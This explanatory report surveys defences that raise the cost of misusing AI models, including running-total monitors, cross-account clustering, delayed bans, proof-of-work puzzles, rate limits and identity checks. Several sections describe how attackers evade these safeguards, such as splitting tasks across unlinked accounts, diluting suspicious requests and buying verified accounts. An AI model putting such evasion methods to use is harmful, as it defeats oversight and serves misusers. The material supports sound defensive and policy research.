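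A running total also depends on the scores that go into it. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested the same formula on instructions that an attacker had planted in the material an agent reads. In tasks where the planted instructions scored slightly above k, they raised the total more than harmless insertions did. In a wider range of tasks, the detector scored planted instructions and ordinary steps about the same, so the total was useless. The experiment included only four attacks in the successful case and three in the other, but the arithmetic supports Corll's conclusion that accumulation can only amplify a weak signal already present in the scores.

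*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of defences for open-weight models, tested a cumulative-sum monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations. The monitor caught only 12.11% of the successful attacks, with a false-positive rate of 15.1%, so it did no better than flagging conversations at random.

### Conversation, account or whole traffic

A wider view makes slow attacks easier to find, but the developer has to keep more data and study more of what users do:

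| | Conversation | Account | Whole traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | The messages so far | Earlier conversations, or the most suspicious parts of them | Scores and summaries from many users |
| Linking | None | Every conversation to a lasting account | Accounts to one another, by content, timing or payment details |
| Storage | Until the conversation ends | Weeks or months per user | The most, although grouping similar requests reduces it |
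| Privacy | Little beyond what a filter already reads | A history of each user's suspicious requests | Comparisons between people who have no connection |
| What an attacker needs to escape | A new conversation | A new account | Accounts and requests that appear unrelated |

The six messages in the earlier example show why linking accounts matters. If the attacker sends them in turn through three accounts, messages 1 and 4 come from the first, 2 and 5 from the second, and 3 and 6 from the third. The accounts' running totals end at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, all far below the limit of 0.9. The developer can calculate the combined total of 1.0, which is over the limit, only if it knows that the accounts belong together.

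### Query histories and image classifiers

Researchers first tried this kind of defence on image classifiers, where an attacker often needs thousands of queries with near-copies of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for suspicious sequences. The system measured how closely each new picture resembled the most similar ones in the history. The paper also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to get round such a defence.

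The following year, *Blacklight* (2020) proposed a faster version and criticised the 2019 original, which emptied its history after each detection to save computing time. The original therefore caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could carry on. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues published attacks on the newer systems in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-Box Attacks*. Lowering the similarity needed to flag a query would catch more attacks but also flag more customers who send similar pictures for ordinary reasons. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) studied the limits of such defences mathematically.

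Searching for a jailbreak can leave a similar trail. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) advises services to log near-copies of requests they have refused and sudden changes in what a user seems to want. Split tasks are harder to find this way because the pieces don't have to resemble each other and the model may not have refused any of them.

### Reading the whole conversation

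Monitors are now often language models, so they can read a whole conversation and judge where it is going. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 records of agents at work. With a false-positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor that judged each of the agent's messages alone caught 78.4% of split tasks, while one that read the whole conversation caught 95.6%.

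These figures count a flag at any point in the conversation. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time, meaning after the agent had committed itself to something harmful but before it completed the attacker's goal. The monitor that caught 95.6% of the tasks first flagged only 16.6% of them in that window, and the best set-up did so for 49.5%.

Nearly all of the badly timed flags were too early. Early flags can be useful, and many of the whole-conversation monitor's fell on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. But other monitors flagged preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of the 21 cases that the team inspected, nothing harmful had happened. Most of the models tested as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. A developer who closed accounts because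 of these flags would punish people for requests that the agent had already refused.

One language model wrote the agents' messages and invented the results of their actions, and nobody in the main test was trying to evade the monitors. The monitors would therefore probably catch a real attacker less often. The test also allowed a false positive rate of up to 10%, which is much higher than a large service could accept.

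### Remembering a user's most suspicious requests

A monitor for a whole account can't reread everything the user has written. If it checks only the most recent messages, which is the simplest solution, an attacker can send enough harmless requests to push the suspicious ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from histories of up to 400, and gave this shortlist to a language model.

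With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users, but with a smaller filter that the team had trained on the same attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The shortlist evidently helps most when the judge can work out how the requests fit together. Harmless requests in between still raised the number of false positives considerably, because a filter that wrongly flags one prompt in 50 will flag several in any long history.

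*Magnet* (2026) proposes that experts list the components a known attack requires and that the system count how many of them a user has collected across separate sessions. A reviewer can check a count such as "four of the six components" much more easily than an unexplained score. But experts have to describe the attack beforehand, so a new kind of attack may not match any list.

### Looking across accounts

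Batch-level monitoring has to find a few attack requests among a very large number of harmless ones. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) simulates this with 26 attack scenarios, which together contain 109 attack messages in a set of about 1,100 sessions. Around 1,000 of the sessions contain no attack. Real traffic would contain a smaller proportion of attacks.

Some attacks change the overall mix of requests. People who want to copy a model, for example, send it many questions that are each unremarkable. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of recent queries with a sample of normal ones and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. The method worked for 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic, both on single users and on mixed traffic from many users. After an alarm on mixed traffic, the developer still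 has to find the accounts responsible.

Davis Brown, who led the 2025 work on shortlists, has since led the development of a monitor that looks for related requests from different accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues first built a test attack in which one model divides difficult cybersecurity tasks among agents in separate accounts. The dividing model solved none of the tasks by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% with help from stronger agents that were not told the overall goal. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught this attack only about 20% of the time, although it caught nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation.

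The new monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in the cluster of earlier requests it most resembles.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. The system adds up the highest scores and checks whether the sum passes a limit.
4. If it does, or if the latest request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related entries together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

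A service with a million stored requests would need a million comparisons to check a new request against all of them. Grouping the stored requests into 1,000 clusters reduces this to 1,000 comparisons. Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay.

In a test with ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of the attack campaigns, with false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. The standard monitor caught 75.0%, with a false-positive rate of 2.72%. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. This may matter more than the modest rise in the catch rate, because an attacker who loses the accounts halfway through has already paid for them but hasn't finished the attack.

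The advantage shrank as the team added more harmless traffic, which is a concern because a real service may have thousands of harmless conversations for every attack. During two months of attacks by people who knew how the monitor worked, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompts in several accounts. Batch-level monitoring can thus raise the reuse cost u as well as the cost of a split task.

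### When accounts cannot be linked

Clustering fails if nothing connects the attacker's requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that this limit applies to every monitor, however clever. Suppose three unrelated people each ask for one piece of a harmful task, or one attacker asks for the same pieces through three accounts. If the service receives the same requests in both cases, every monitor must treat them alike, because the only difference is who puts the answers together afterwards.

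A service can still defend itself if its honest users behave differently from its attackers. If honest users who ask for such pieces usually have long-standing accounts, a request from a new account is a warning sign. But if many honest requests also come from new accounts, the service has to block both the honest requests and the attacks, or neither.

Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. Attackers succeeded 47.2% of the time when they followed a fixed plan and 99.4% of the time when they learned from which requests the service allowed or blocked. AISI's automated jailbreak also needed only a yes or no from each query.

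The harmless requests in this test were unusually hard to tell from the attack because the team had matched them to it. Most requests to a real service are unrelated to any dangerous task, and real attackers make mistakes that connect their accounts, such as using the same payment card. The result is best read as a limit on monitoring against attackers who make no such mistakes. Sun and colleagues conclude that to stop these attackers, a service needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for each new identity.

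### How a developer monitors in practice

Anthropic has described a system that summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that it can find harm visible only in aggregate. The company's example is a click farm, which produces fake clicks or engagement in bulk and where each request may look trivial. Anthropic gives the monitoring model a list of possible harms and instructs it to also flag clearly harmful use that the list does not describe precisely. People then review what it flags. The method works alongside Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping similar interactions, and conventional classifiers.

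The summaries may hold the same sensitive facts as the conversations, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to both. These rules limit who can read the material, but the company is still examining its customers' conversations for patterns. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions".

Anthropic combines real-time classifiers with slower checks to protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists a bug bounty, threat-intelligence partnerships and offline classification, which examines traffic after the event. These checks are meant to find universal jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers have missed, so that the company can respond quickly.

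Slow checks can find an operation that isn't apparent from any single session. Brown and colleagues cite a case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets around the world and split the work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic later uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, but by then the attackers had already used the agent.

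### Acting at once or later

A developer who detects an attack can block it immediately or wait before doing anything the attacker would notice. Blocking immediately denies the attacker the answer, but it reveals which request was detected, so the attacker can change it and try again.

Delayed enforcement hides what triggered it. If an attacker sends 500 messages in a day and the developer closes the account that night, the cause could have been any one of the messages or the pattern as a whole. To find out which, the attacker would have to repeat parts of the work from new accounts and wait another day for each result. This most hinders attackers who learn from every reply. The developer can also use the delay to look for related accounts and collect examples for a patch.

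While a developer waits to ban an attacker, the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who makes 200 attempts a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, has an 18% chance of finding a jailbreak if the developer waits a day and a 75% chance if the developer waits a week. Delay is even riskier when the attacker splits a task into pieces, because every piece may produce a useful answer. Pramod and colleagues also point out that data theft can't be undone.

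Some delay is unavoidable, because a pattern has to exist before anyone can notice it, and the developer can only choose how much more to add. For the most dangerous subjects, it makes sense to block the answer at once but wait before closing the account. The attacker then learns that the attempt failed, but not whether the account is under suspicion. For misuse that does its damage gradually, such as a click farm or an attempt to copy a model, waiting a few days does less harm and may expose more of the operation.

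Closing related accounts together also reveals less to the attacker than closing them one by one. If the defender closes one of 20 accounts, the attacker can compare it with the 19 still open and work out what it did differently. Closing all 20 on the same day leaves the attacker with nothing to compare, and they have to pay for 20 new accounts before starting again.

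## What do delays, puzzles, limits and bans add to the price?

A developer can make attacks more expensive without recognising the attackers, by adding friction for every user. Computer scientists have developed this idea most fully for proof of work, first against junk mail and later against people who copy models.

### A puzzle before each answer

In a proof-of-work scheme, the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before the service responds. The usual puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The service sends a short text, and the computer must find text to add to it that makes the hash begin with k zeros. The best known method is to try one candidate after another. Each try has a 1 in 2^k chance of working, so the search takes 2^k tries on average, while the service can check the result with a single hash. At a million tries a second,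 a computer needs about one second for k = 20, two seconds for k = 21 and 18 minutes for k = 30.

The idea goes back to *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993), which proposed that every sender compute a "pricing function" for each message. The function had to be moderately hard to compute and easy to check, and computing it in bulk could not reduce the work per message. In the paper's example, computing the function takes ten seconds and checking the result takes a hundredth of a second. A central authority would hold a secret shortcut for approved bulk mailings, and recipients could exempt regular correspondents.

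Adam Back came up with the hash puzzle independently in 1997. In *Hashcash* (Back, 2002), each solution names the service and can include the time, so nobody can use it twice or at another service. In a later version, the server sets the puzzle. It can then require more zeros when it is busy, and an attacker can't solve puzzles for a year and use all the solutions on one day. Back also pointed out that a single client can easily pose as many clients. A scheme that requires more work from some users than others has to account for that.

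### One price for everyone

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard an e-mail puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and assumed that the spammer wanted another $1 in profit. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents a message and might do so again, in which case they would need to send 2,000 messages a day to earn the $2. To limit a machine to 2,000 messages, each puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds (86,400 seconds in a day / 2,000). This limit is 33 times the 60 or so legitimate messages that an average computer sent each day, not counting mailing lists. But spammers would buy fast machines, which would still be four times as fast as slow ones even on puzzles designed to narrow the gap. That cuts the margin for honest senders from 33 times what they need to about eight.

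Many spammers use other people's computers instead of buying their own. If they controlled a million hijacked computers, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate e-mail would mean limiting each computer to 250 messages a day. That would require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve for each message, and would leave a margin of about four.

Laurie and Clayton then looked at one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Most sent fewer than 60 messages, but 0.6% sent more than eight times that number and 1.6% more than four times. Honest people send mail in bursts, whereas a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night. On hourly figures, the two puzzles would have hindered 5% and 13% of customers. Laurie and Clayton concluded that puzzles hard enough to stop spammers would also stop too many honest senders, and that a workable scheme would need a gap of many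 orders of magnitude between the two groups.

The same calculation makes puzzles look worse as a defence for a language model. AISI's automated attack made 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers. Solving a ten-second puzzle before each one would take one processor core 6.6 million seconds, or 76 days. If a core rents for five cents an hour (an illustrative price), that comes to about $92, less than the $330 the attack cost in query fees. An attacker with enough cores could solve all the puzzles in an afternoon. Honest users would wait an extra ten seconds for every answer, and longer on an old phone.

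### Charging suspects more

Replies to Laurie and Clayton mostly accepted the arithmetic but dropped the assumption that everybody must do the same work. Back objected that senders could solve a puzzle only when they wrote to someone for the first time. Laurie quoted this objection in an e-mail, *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), and answered that the paper had set out to test the puzzle by itself, and that such additions bring many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed to require a puzzle only for messages that a spam filter already suspects.

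Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, set the difficulty of each puzzle by the sender's reputation, so that newcomers and recently caught spammers get a hard puzzle and senders with a clean record get an easy one. Liu simulated this with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest mail. Spammers spent about 349 seconds on each message, close to what Laurie and Clayton had asked for, while honest senders spent about 52 seconds.

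Those numbers are encouraging, but they depend mostly on the filter, which could simply discard 99 of every 100 spam messages itself. The proposal's treatment of newcomers is more useful. If every new sender starts at the high price, a spammer who has lost one identity gains much less from a new one. This doesn't help against a hijacked machine with a good record, at least until the filter catches its first spam.

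### Puzzles that follow the leak

The clearest design of this kind for models comes from Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. They wanted to stop model extraction, in which someone copies a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Their service charges each user according to how much its answers have given away:

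1. The developer trains a set of "teacher" models, 50 or 250 in the experiments, on parts of the original training data. For each query, the teachers vote on the answer. If nearly all agree, the answer reveals little about the training data, and if they are split it reveals more. The exact measure comes from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how much an output gives away about the data behind it.
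2. The service adds the result to the user's running total and compares it with the total expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries.
3. The difference x sets the time the next puzzle should take, through the formula a^x. With the team's value of a = 1.0075, every further 93 units double the time.
4. The service converts that time into a number of leading zeros, and releases the answer when the user's computer has solved the puzzle.

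The original Hashcash program counted zeros in hexadecimal notation, where each extra zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder. That was too coarse, since five zeros took under a second and six could take 20 seconds or more. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore counted zeros in binary, where each extra zero only doubles the work. The scheme doesn't change the model or its answers, and it stores only one number per user.

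The team tested it on small image classifiers. The headline figures are up to 100 times the effort for attackers and up to twice the effort for ordinary users. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the detailed results are:

| Who asks | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 66% |
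| Attacker with the right kind of pictures | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 92% |
| Attacker with other pictures | 9,000 | 148 | 23,921 | 64% |
| Attacker with other pictures | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 88% |
| Attacker with artificial pictures | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87% |

(The ordinary user isn't trying to copy anything. The 66% is what a copy trained on those answers would achieve.)

The second row shows a weakness in the defence. An attacker who already had pictures of the right kind, and used a training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures, made the best copy and faced no greater burden than an ordinary user. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that such pictures may be hard to collect, which is a fair point about data such as medical scans but less so about text.

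The scheme is also very sensitive to small differences in how much information a user extracts. Across 9,000 queries, the attacker with other pictures extracted only 18% more information than the ordinary user, by the team's measure, but took 131 times as long. An honest customer with unusual pictures might be slowed just as much, because the team assumed in its experiments that honest users send typical ones.

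A tiny cost is still small after a hundredfold increase. The 86,185 seconds in the fourth row are about 24 hours on one machine, which would cost about $1.20 at five cents an hour. Requiring thirteen more zero bits on every puzzle would raise that to almost $10,000. But it would also raise the ordinary user's extra 34 seconds to more than three days, or about half a minute per picture, which is close to Laurie and Clayton's 43 seconds. A steeper formula could spare typical users by giving everyone else harder puzzles, but honest people with unusual needs would then wait longer.

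Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One chose the queries that seemed likely to leak least, which reduced the work required but usually made the copy worse. Another knew exactly how much each query would leak, but gained nothing because queries with the right kind of pictures all leak about the same amount. These tests are sensible, but other people can usually find stronger attacks on a defence than its inventors do, as Nasr and colleagues showed for jailbreaks.

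The larger gap is that the running total belongs to an account, so an attacker can shorten the puzzles by splitting the work across several accounts. The reduction is large because puzzle time grows exponentially with the total. If an attacker's excess reaches 930 units in one account, the next puzzle takes about 1,000 seconds. If the same excess is spread evenly over ten accounts, each has 93 units and its next puzzle takes two seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query by itself, without a running total, so that extra accounts would bring no advantage. They left building and testing this to future work.

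### What came of the idea

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, including Dziedzic, addressed the fake accounts in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023). Their defence protects encoders, models that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. A customer with one task needs only a small region of the encoder's possible outputs, while someone who wants to copy the encoder has to see most of them. The service therefore tracks how much each user has covered and increases a penalty as coverage grows. The penalty could be a fee, computation, delay or reserved disk space, but in the experiments the service added more noise to the answers. It also scrambles each account's answers differently, so an attacker has to use extra queries to work out how answers from different accounts correspond.

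On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced accuracy for honest users only slightly, from 90.4% to 90.2%. For an attacker making 100,000 queries from one account, it cut the copied model's accuracy from 68% to 12%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. Dividing the queries between two accounts raised the copy's accuracy to 40%, but dividing them among six raised it only to 27%. Few other defences reduce the benefit of adding more accounts in this way.

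Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, extended the approach to language models, using multiple-choice questions and services that return a score for each option. Flagged accounts keep working but receive scores with random noise added. An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a question and averaging the scores, but halving it takes four queries, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100. Wang and colleagues proved that no other calculation does better than averaging for a single question. A wrongly flagged customer gets less accurate scores instead of a closed account, so the developer can flag accounts more readily. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who trains a copy of the model on noisy answers to many different questions, and Wang and colleagues say the minimum cost of that attack is still an open problem.

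Other work on language models has also focused on making answers less useful for copying a model, rather than on raising the cost of each query. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how a model picks its words so that its answers make poor training material, and *DistillGuard* (2026) compares several defences that act on a model's output. All of these defences guard against copying, not jailbreaks.

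A calibrated puzzle against jailbreaks would need another way to set its difficulty, since a jailbreaker isn't after the training data. The obvious candidate is the suspicion score from a safeguard classifier, but the difficulty would then reveal the score. An attacker who gets a 22-bit puzzle for one prompt and a 20-bit puzzle for the next learns that the second looked less suspicious, which is the kind of feedback that uninformative refusals remove. AISI's attack succeeded with less feedback than that. A developer could limit the leak by basing the difficulty on the account's whole record and changing it only once a day, say, though the difficulty would then respond more slowly to suspicious prompts.

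Chat services do run related automatic checks. In a forum comment, MyNameIsNickT, who writes as a member of OpenAI's integrity team, said that ChatGPT's checks protect it from bots, scraping and fraud so that scarce processors serve real people, and that most users barely notice them. Such checks make it more expensive to automate requests, whatever their content.

### Limits, delays and CAPTCHAs

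A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. At 1,000 a day, one account would need 660 days to send AISI's 660,000 queries, but 100 accounts could send them in a week. The attacker must either wait or buy more accounts, so the limit's effect depends on what an account costs. Limits on network addresses have the same weakness. Another commenter in MyNameIsNickT's thread, who runs a website, found them useless against crawlers that used a new address for every request.

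A limit also has to be higher than what busy customers need, and attackers can keep each account below that level. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy Claude that made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer could easily reach in a few weeks.

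Delaying replies works much better against people than against programs. Going by Gray Swan's figures, it takes about 71 attempts to get one harmful chemical answer from GPT-6.2 Astra. If an expert who costs $150 an hour waits 30 seconds after each attempt, the delays add 36 minutes and $89. A program that makes its attempts in parallel loses little time, and a delay, unlike a puzzle, doesn't occupy its processor. The developer could instead double the delay after every flag, starting at one second. Fifteen flags then add up to more than nine hours of waiting. But a new account starts at one second again, so the attacker will buy one once that costs less than waiting.

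CAPTCHAs, tests in which a visitor reads distorted letters or picks out pictures, require human attention. A lecture on big data at the University of San Francisco (2017) called them "basically proof-of-work systems for humans". They have the same weakness as the e-mail puzzle, because an attacker can pay other people to solve them. If each CAPTCHA cost a fifth of a cent to solve, an invented price, requiring one before each of 660,000 queries would add $1,320. That is four times the query fees in AISI's attack, but still small compared with the months of skilled work that went into it. Honest users would also have to solve one for each question.

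### What an account costs

An attacker can get around limits, growing delays and running totals by using another account. The price of that account depends on what the developer asks for at registration.

Many online services ask for a phone number and send a code to it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index of the price of such a verification for a fake account on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the team's leaders, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

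Attackers pay a little more than the list price because some purchases fail. When the team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. At 26 cents a try, with no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first seller and 29 cents from the second. Prices also rise with demand. In the month before national elections, verifications for Telegram and WhatsApp cost 12% and 15% more in the country holding the election. On services where the country of registration doesn't matter, attackers can buy numbers wherever they are cheapest, so a developer who accepts numbers from every country makes them pay a list price of only eight cents.

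Asking for identity documents should cost attackers more. In June 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these users must show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie, and the whole check usually takes less than five minutes.

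Sellers already offer ways past the identity checks. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026) reported on 13 November that Russians were overpaying for Claude accounts that weren't guaranteed to work. Later that month, Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) described a shadow business that passes the check with documents from citizens of other former Soviet states. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) described synthetic documents and stand-ins who hold accounts for other people. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported that some users complained of bans after verifying with Russian passports. Many of the sellers' customers are presumably ordinary people whom Anthropic doesn't serve, but the same sellers could supply an attacker. The Cambridge index covers only phone checks, so there is no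 comparable price series for accounts that have passed an identity check.

### What a ban adds

A ban makes the attacker pay the price of an account again and again. If an attack draws a certain number of flags, and the developer closes an account after a fixed number of them, then

cost of bans = (flags ÷ flags allowed per account) × price of an account

A hypothetical attack that draws 100,000 flags from a service that closes each account after 20 flags would use up 5,000 accounts. Those accounts would cost the attacker $10,000 at $2 each, or $250,000 at $50 each. If opening an account required only an American phone check, at the average price of 26 cents, all 5,000 would cost $1,300.

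If the developer closes an account after 20 flags, each flagged attempt costs the attacker a twentieth of the account's price, which is 10 cents for a $2 account and $2.50 for a $50 one. AISI's attack cost about 0.05 cents per query in fees, so even with $2 accounts a flagged query would be about 200 times as expensive. No puzzle that honest users would tolerate adds nearly as much. Apart from false positives, the charge also falls only on suspicious requests. Closing accounts after five flags instead of 20 would have the same effect on the attacker as quadrupling the price of an account, but it would shut out more honest users.

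Bans and identity checks add little cost unless they are combined. A one-off $50 identity check hardly matters to someone planning 100,000 attempts, and without a check, a banned attacker can open another account for a few cents. With both in place, the attacker has to pay the $50 again for each new account, 5,000 times in all. A ban costs the attacker only the price of a replacement account, so its effect depends on the identity check.

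Identity checks can raise the price of replacing banned accounts, if the developer keeps a record of whom it has banned. Someone can buy any number of SIM cards but normally has only one or two passports, so after each ban the attacker needs another person's identity. Cheap sellers eventually run out, so the 5,000th account may well cost more than the first. A lasting identity also lets the developer keep a running total for each person, which would otherwise reset with each new account.

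### Pooled and stolen accounts

The calculation assumes that attackers use up their accounts one at a time, but spreading requests across many accounts can avoid the bans. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Anthropic's model with those of unrelated customers. If the invented attack spread its 100,000 flags evenly over 20,000 accounts, each would collect only five, and a service that allows 20 flags per account would close none of them. The attacker could rent a share of the accounts instead of buying them.

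A developer can respond by counting flags across linked accounts. If it can link the 20,000 accounts through payment details or timing, it can close them all, which at $2 each is a loss of $40,000. The reseller who operates the pool bears that loss and has to recover it from all the customers, so it might turn away an attacker who draws too many flags, or charge them extra.

When an attacker uses a stolen account, the ban falls on the rightful owner, who passed the identity check and built up a good record. The attacker pays only what the thief charges, however expensive the check was. Laurie and Clayton described the same problem with hijacked computers, which let attackers solve puzzles on somebody else's machine. Asking for a new selfie when an account suddenly behaves differently would make stolen accounts less useful, but it would also interrupt honest users who have changed jobs or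 taken up a new subject.

Accounts from willing stand-ins are harder to deal with. People who never meant to use the service lose nothing when the developer bans them, so they may spend five minutes in front of a camera for very little money. But if the developer blocks banned identities for good, each person can do this only once. An attacker who needs more replacements than friends and relatives can supply, such as 5,000, then has to recruit strangers, pay them and keep them quiet.

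## Does a higher price deter well-resourced attackers?

An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will attack a model if the expected gain, qV, exceeds the total cost, C, and no cheaper route leads to the same result. Here V is what the harmful help is worth to the attacker, q is the chance of getting it, and C includes labour, fees, accounts and the risk of punishment. Someone with a 50% chance of getting help worth $100,000 would spend up to $50,000. But if a second model offers equally good help for $300, the attacker will switch as soon as attacking the first model costs more than that, and raising the cost further won't prevent any harm.

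Well-resourced attackers are hard to deter with a higher price. A state or large company may gain far more from an attack than it would pay under any plausible charge on attempts, and it has the staff to compare models and find the easiest one to attack.

### From effort to risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, proposed an "uplift model" for judging whether safeguards require enough effort to discourage misuse. They measure this effort by the time an attack takes. The attackers they consider are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. One can apply the same reasoning to states and companies, but the team did not set out to do so.

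The model uses these quantities:

- T is the time an attacker is willing to invest, which varies from person to person. Its probability density is f(t).
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after an investment of time t. This "time-cost curve" has three versions: p_none without an AI assistant, p_pre with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post with safeguards in place.
- Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day when nothing gets in the way.
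- E(r) is the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

If attackers make a attempts a year and each success does damage D on average, the yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral runs over all values of t from zero upwards. It averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The uplift from a guarded assistant is the risk with it minus the risk without any assistant, so the first calculation uses p_post and the second p_none. (The published formula for the second has p_pre, apparently a misprint, since the paper's definitions call for p_none.)

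Safeguards enter through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the attacker makes the same progress but needs E(r) more days to get past them r times. At two requests a day, for example, 60 requests take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards 60 times takes another 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 60 as an attacker facing no safeguards has on day 30.

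To estimate E(r), the developer pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many each tester has completed over time. Clymer and colleagues assess bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves the accounts open but tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. If replacing an account took two days and an attack led to 15 bans, the bans would add 30 days.

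Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err towards overstating the risk. Several of the assumptions fit well-resourced attackers badly. The model assumes that time is the only thing an assistant changes, but a state can hire ten people to do a month's searching in a few days. It also assumes that attempts are independent, but one shared universal jailbreak would reduce E(r) for everyone at once. If a few answers are enough to do serious harm, r is small and the safeguards have few chances to slow an attacker down.

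### How patience changes the result

Take an invented project that needs 30 days with an unguarded model, and suppose that safeguards add another 30. Without AI it would take 90 days. Anyone who puts in the time succeeds. If time budgets follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, the share of attackers willing to spend at least t days is e^(−t/m). The shares who see the project through are:

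| | Time needed | Mean budget of 60 days | Mean budget of 600 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 30 days | 61% | 95% |
| Model with safeguards | 60 days | 37% | 90% |
| No AI | 90 days | 22% | 86% |

Safeguards stop about two in five of the impatient attackers who would otherwise have finished, but only one in twenty of the patient ones. To stop half of each group, a developer would have to add 42 days to the attack for impatient attackers and 416 days for patient ones.

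The bottom row makes the result for patient attackers look less worrying. Most of them would have succeeded without any AI, so the unguarded model raises their success rate by only nine percentage points. The safeguards remove about half of that increase, but they can do little about attacks that would succeed without the model.

That reassurance doesn't hold if the model provides something that patience can't replace. If nobody could finish the project without AI, however long they tried, all of the 90% would be uplift, and the safeguards would have reduced it by only five points. Developers should therefore worry most about patient attackers who can't succeed without the model.

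### Companies that came back after bans

The best-documented attackers of this kind are companies that copy other companies' models through distillation, a form of model extraction. They mostly don't need a jailbreak, because many of their questions are ordinary, but they do face bans, identity checks and classifiers built to detect copying.

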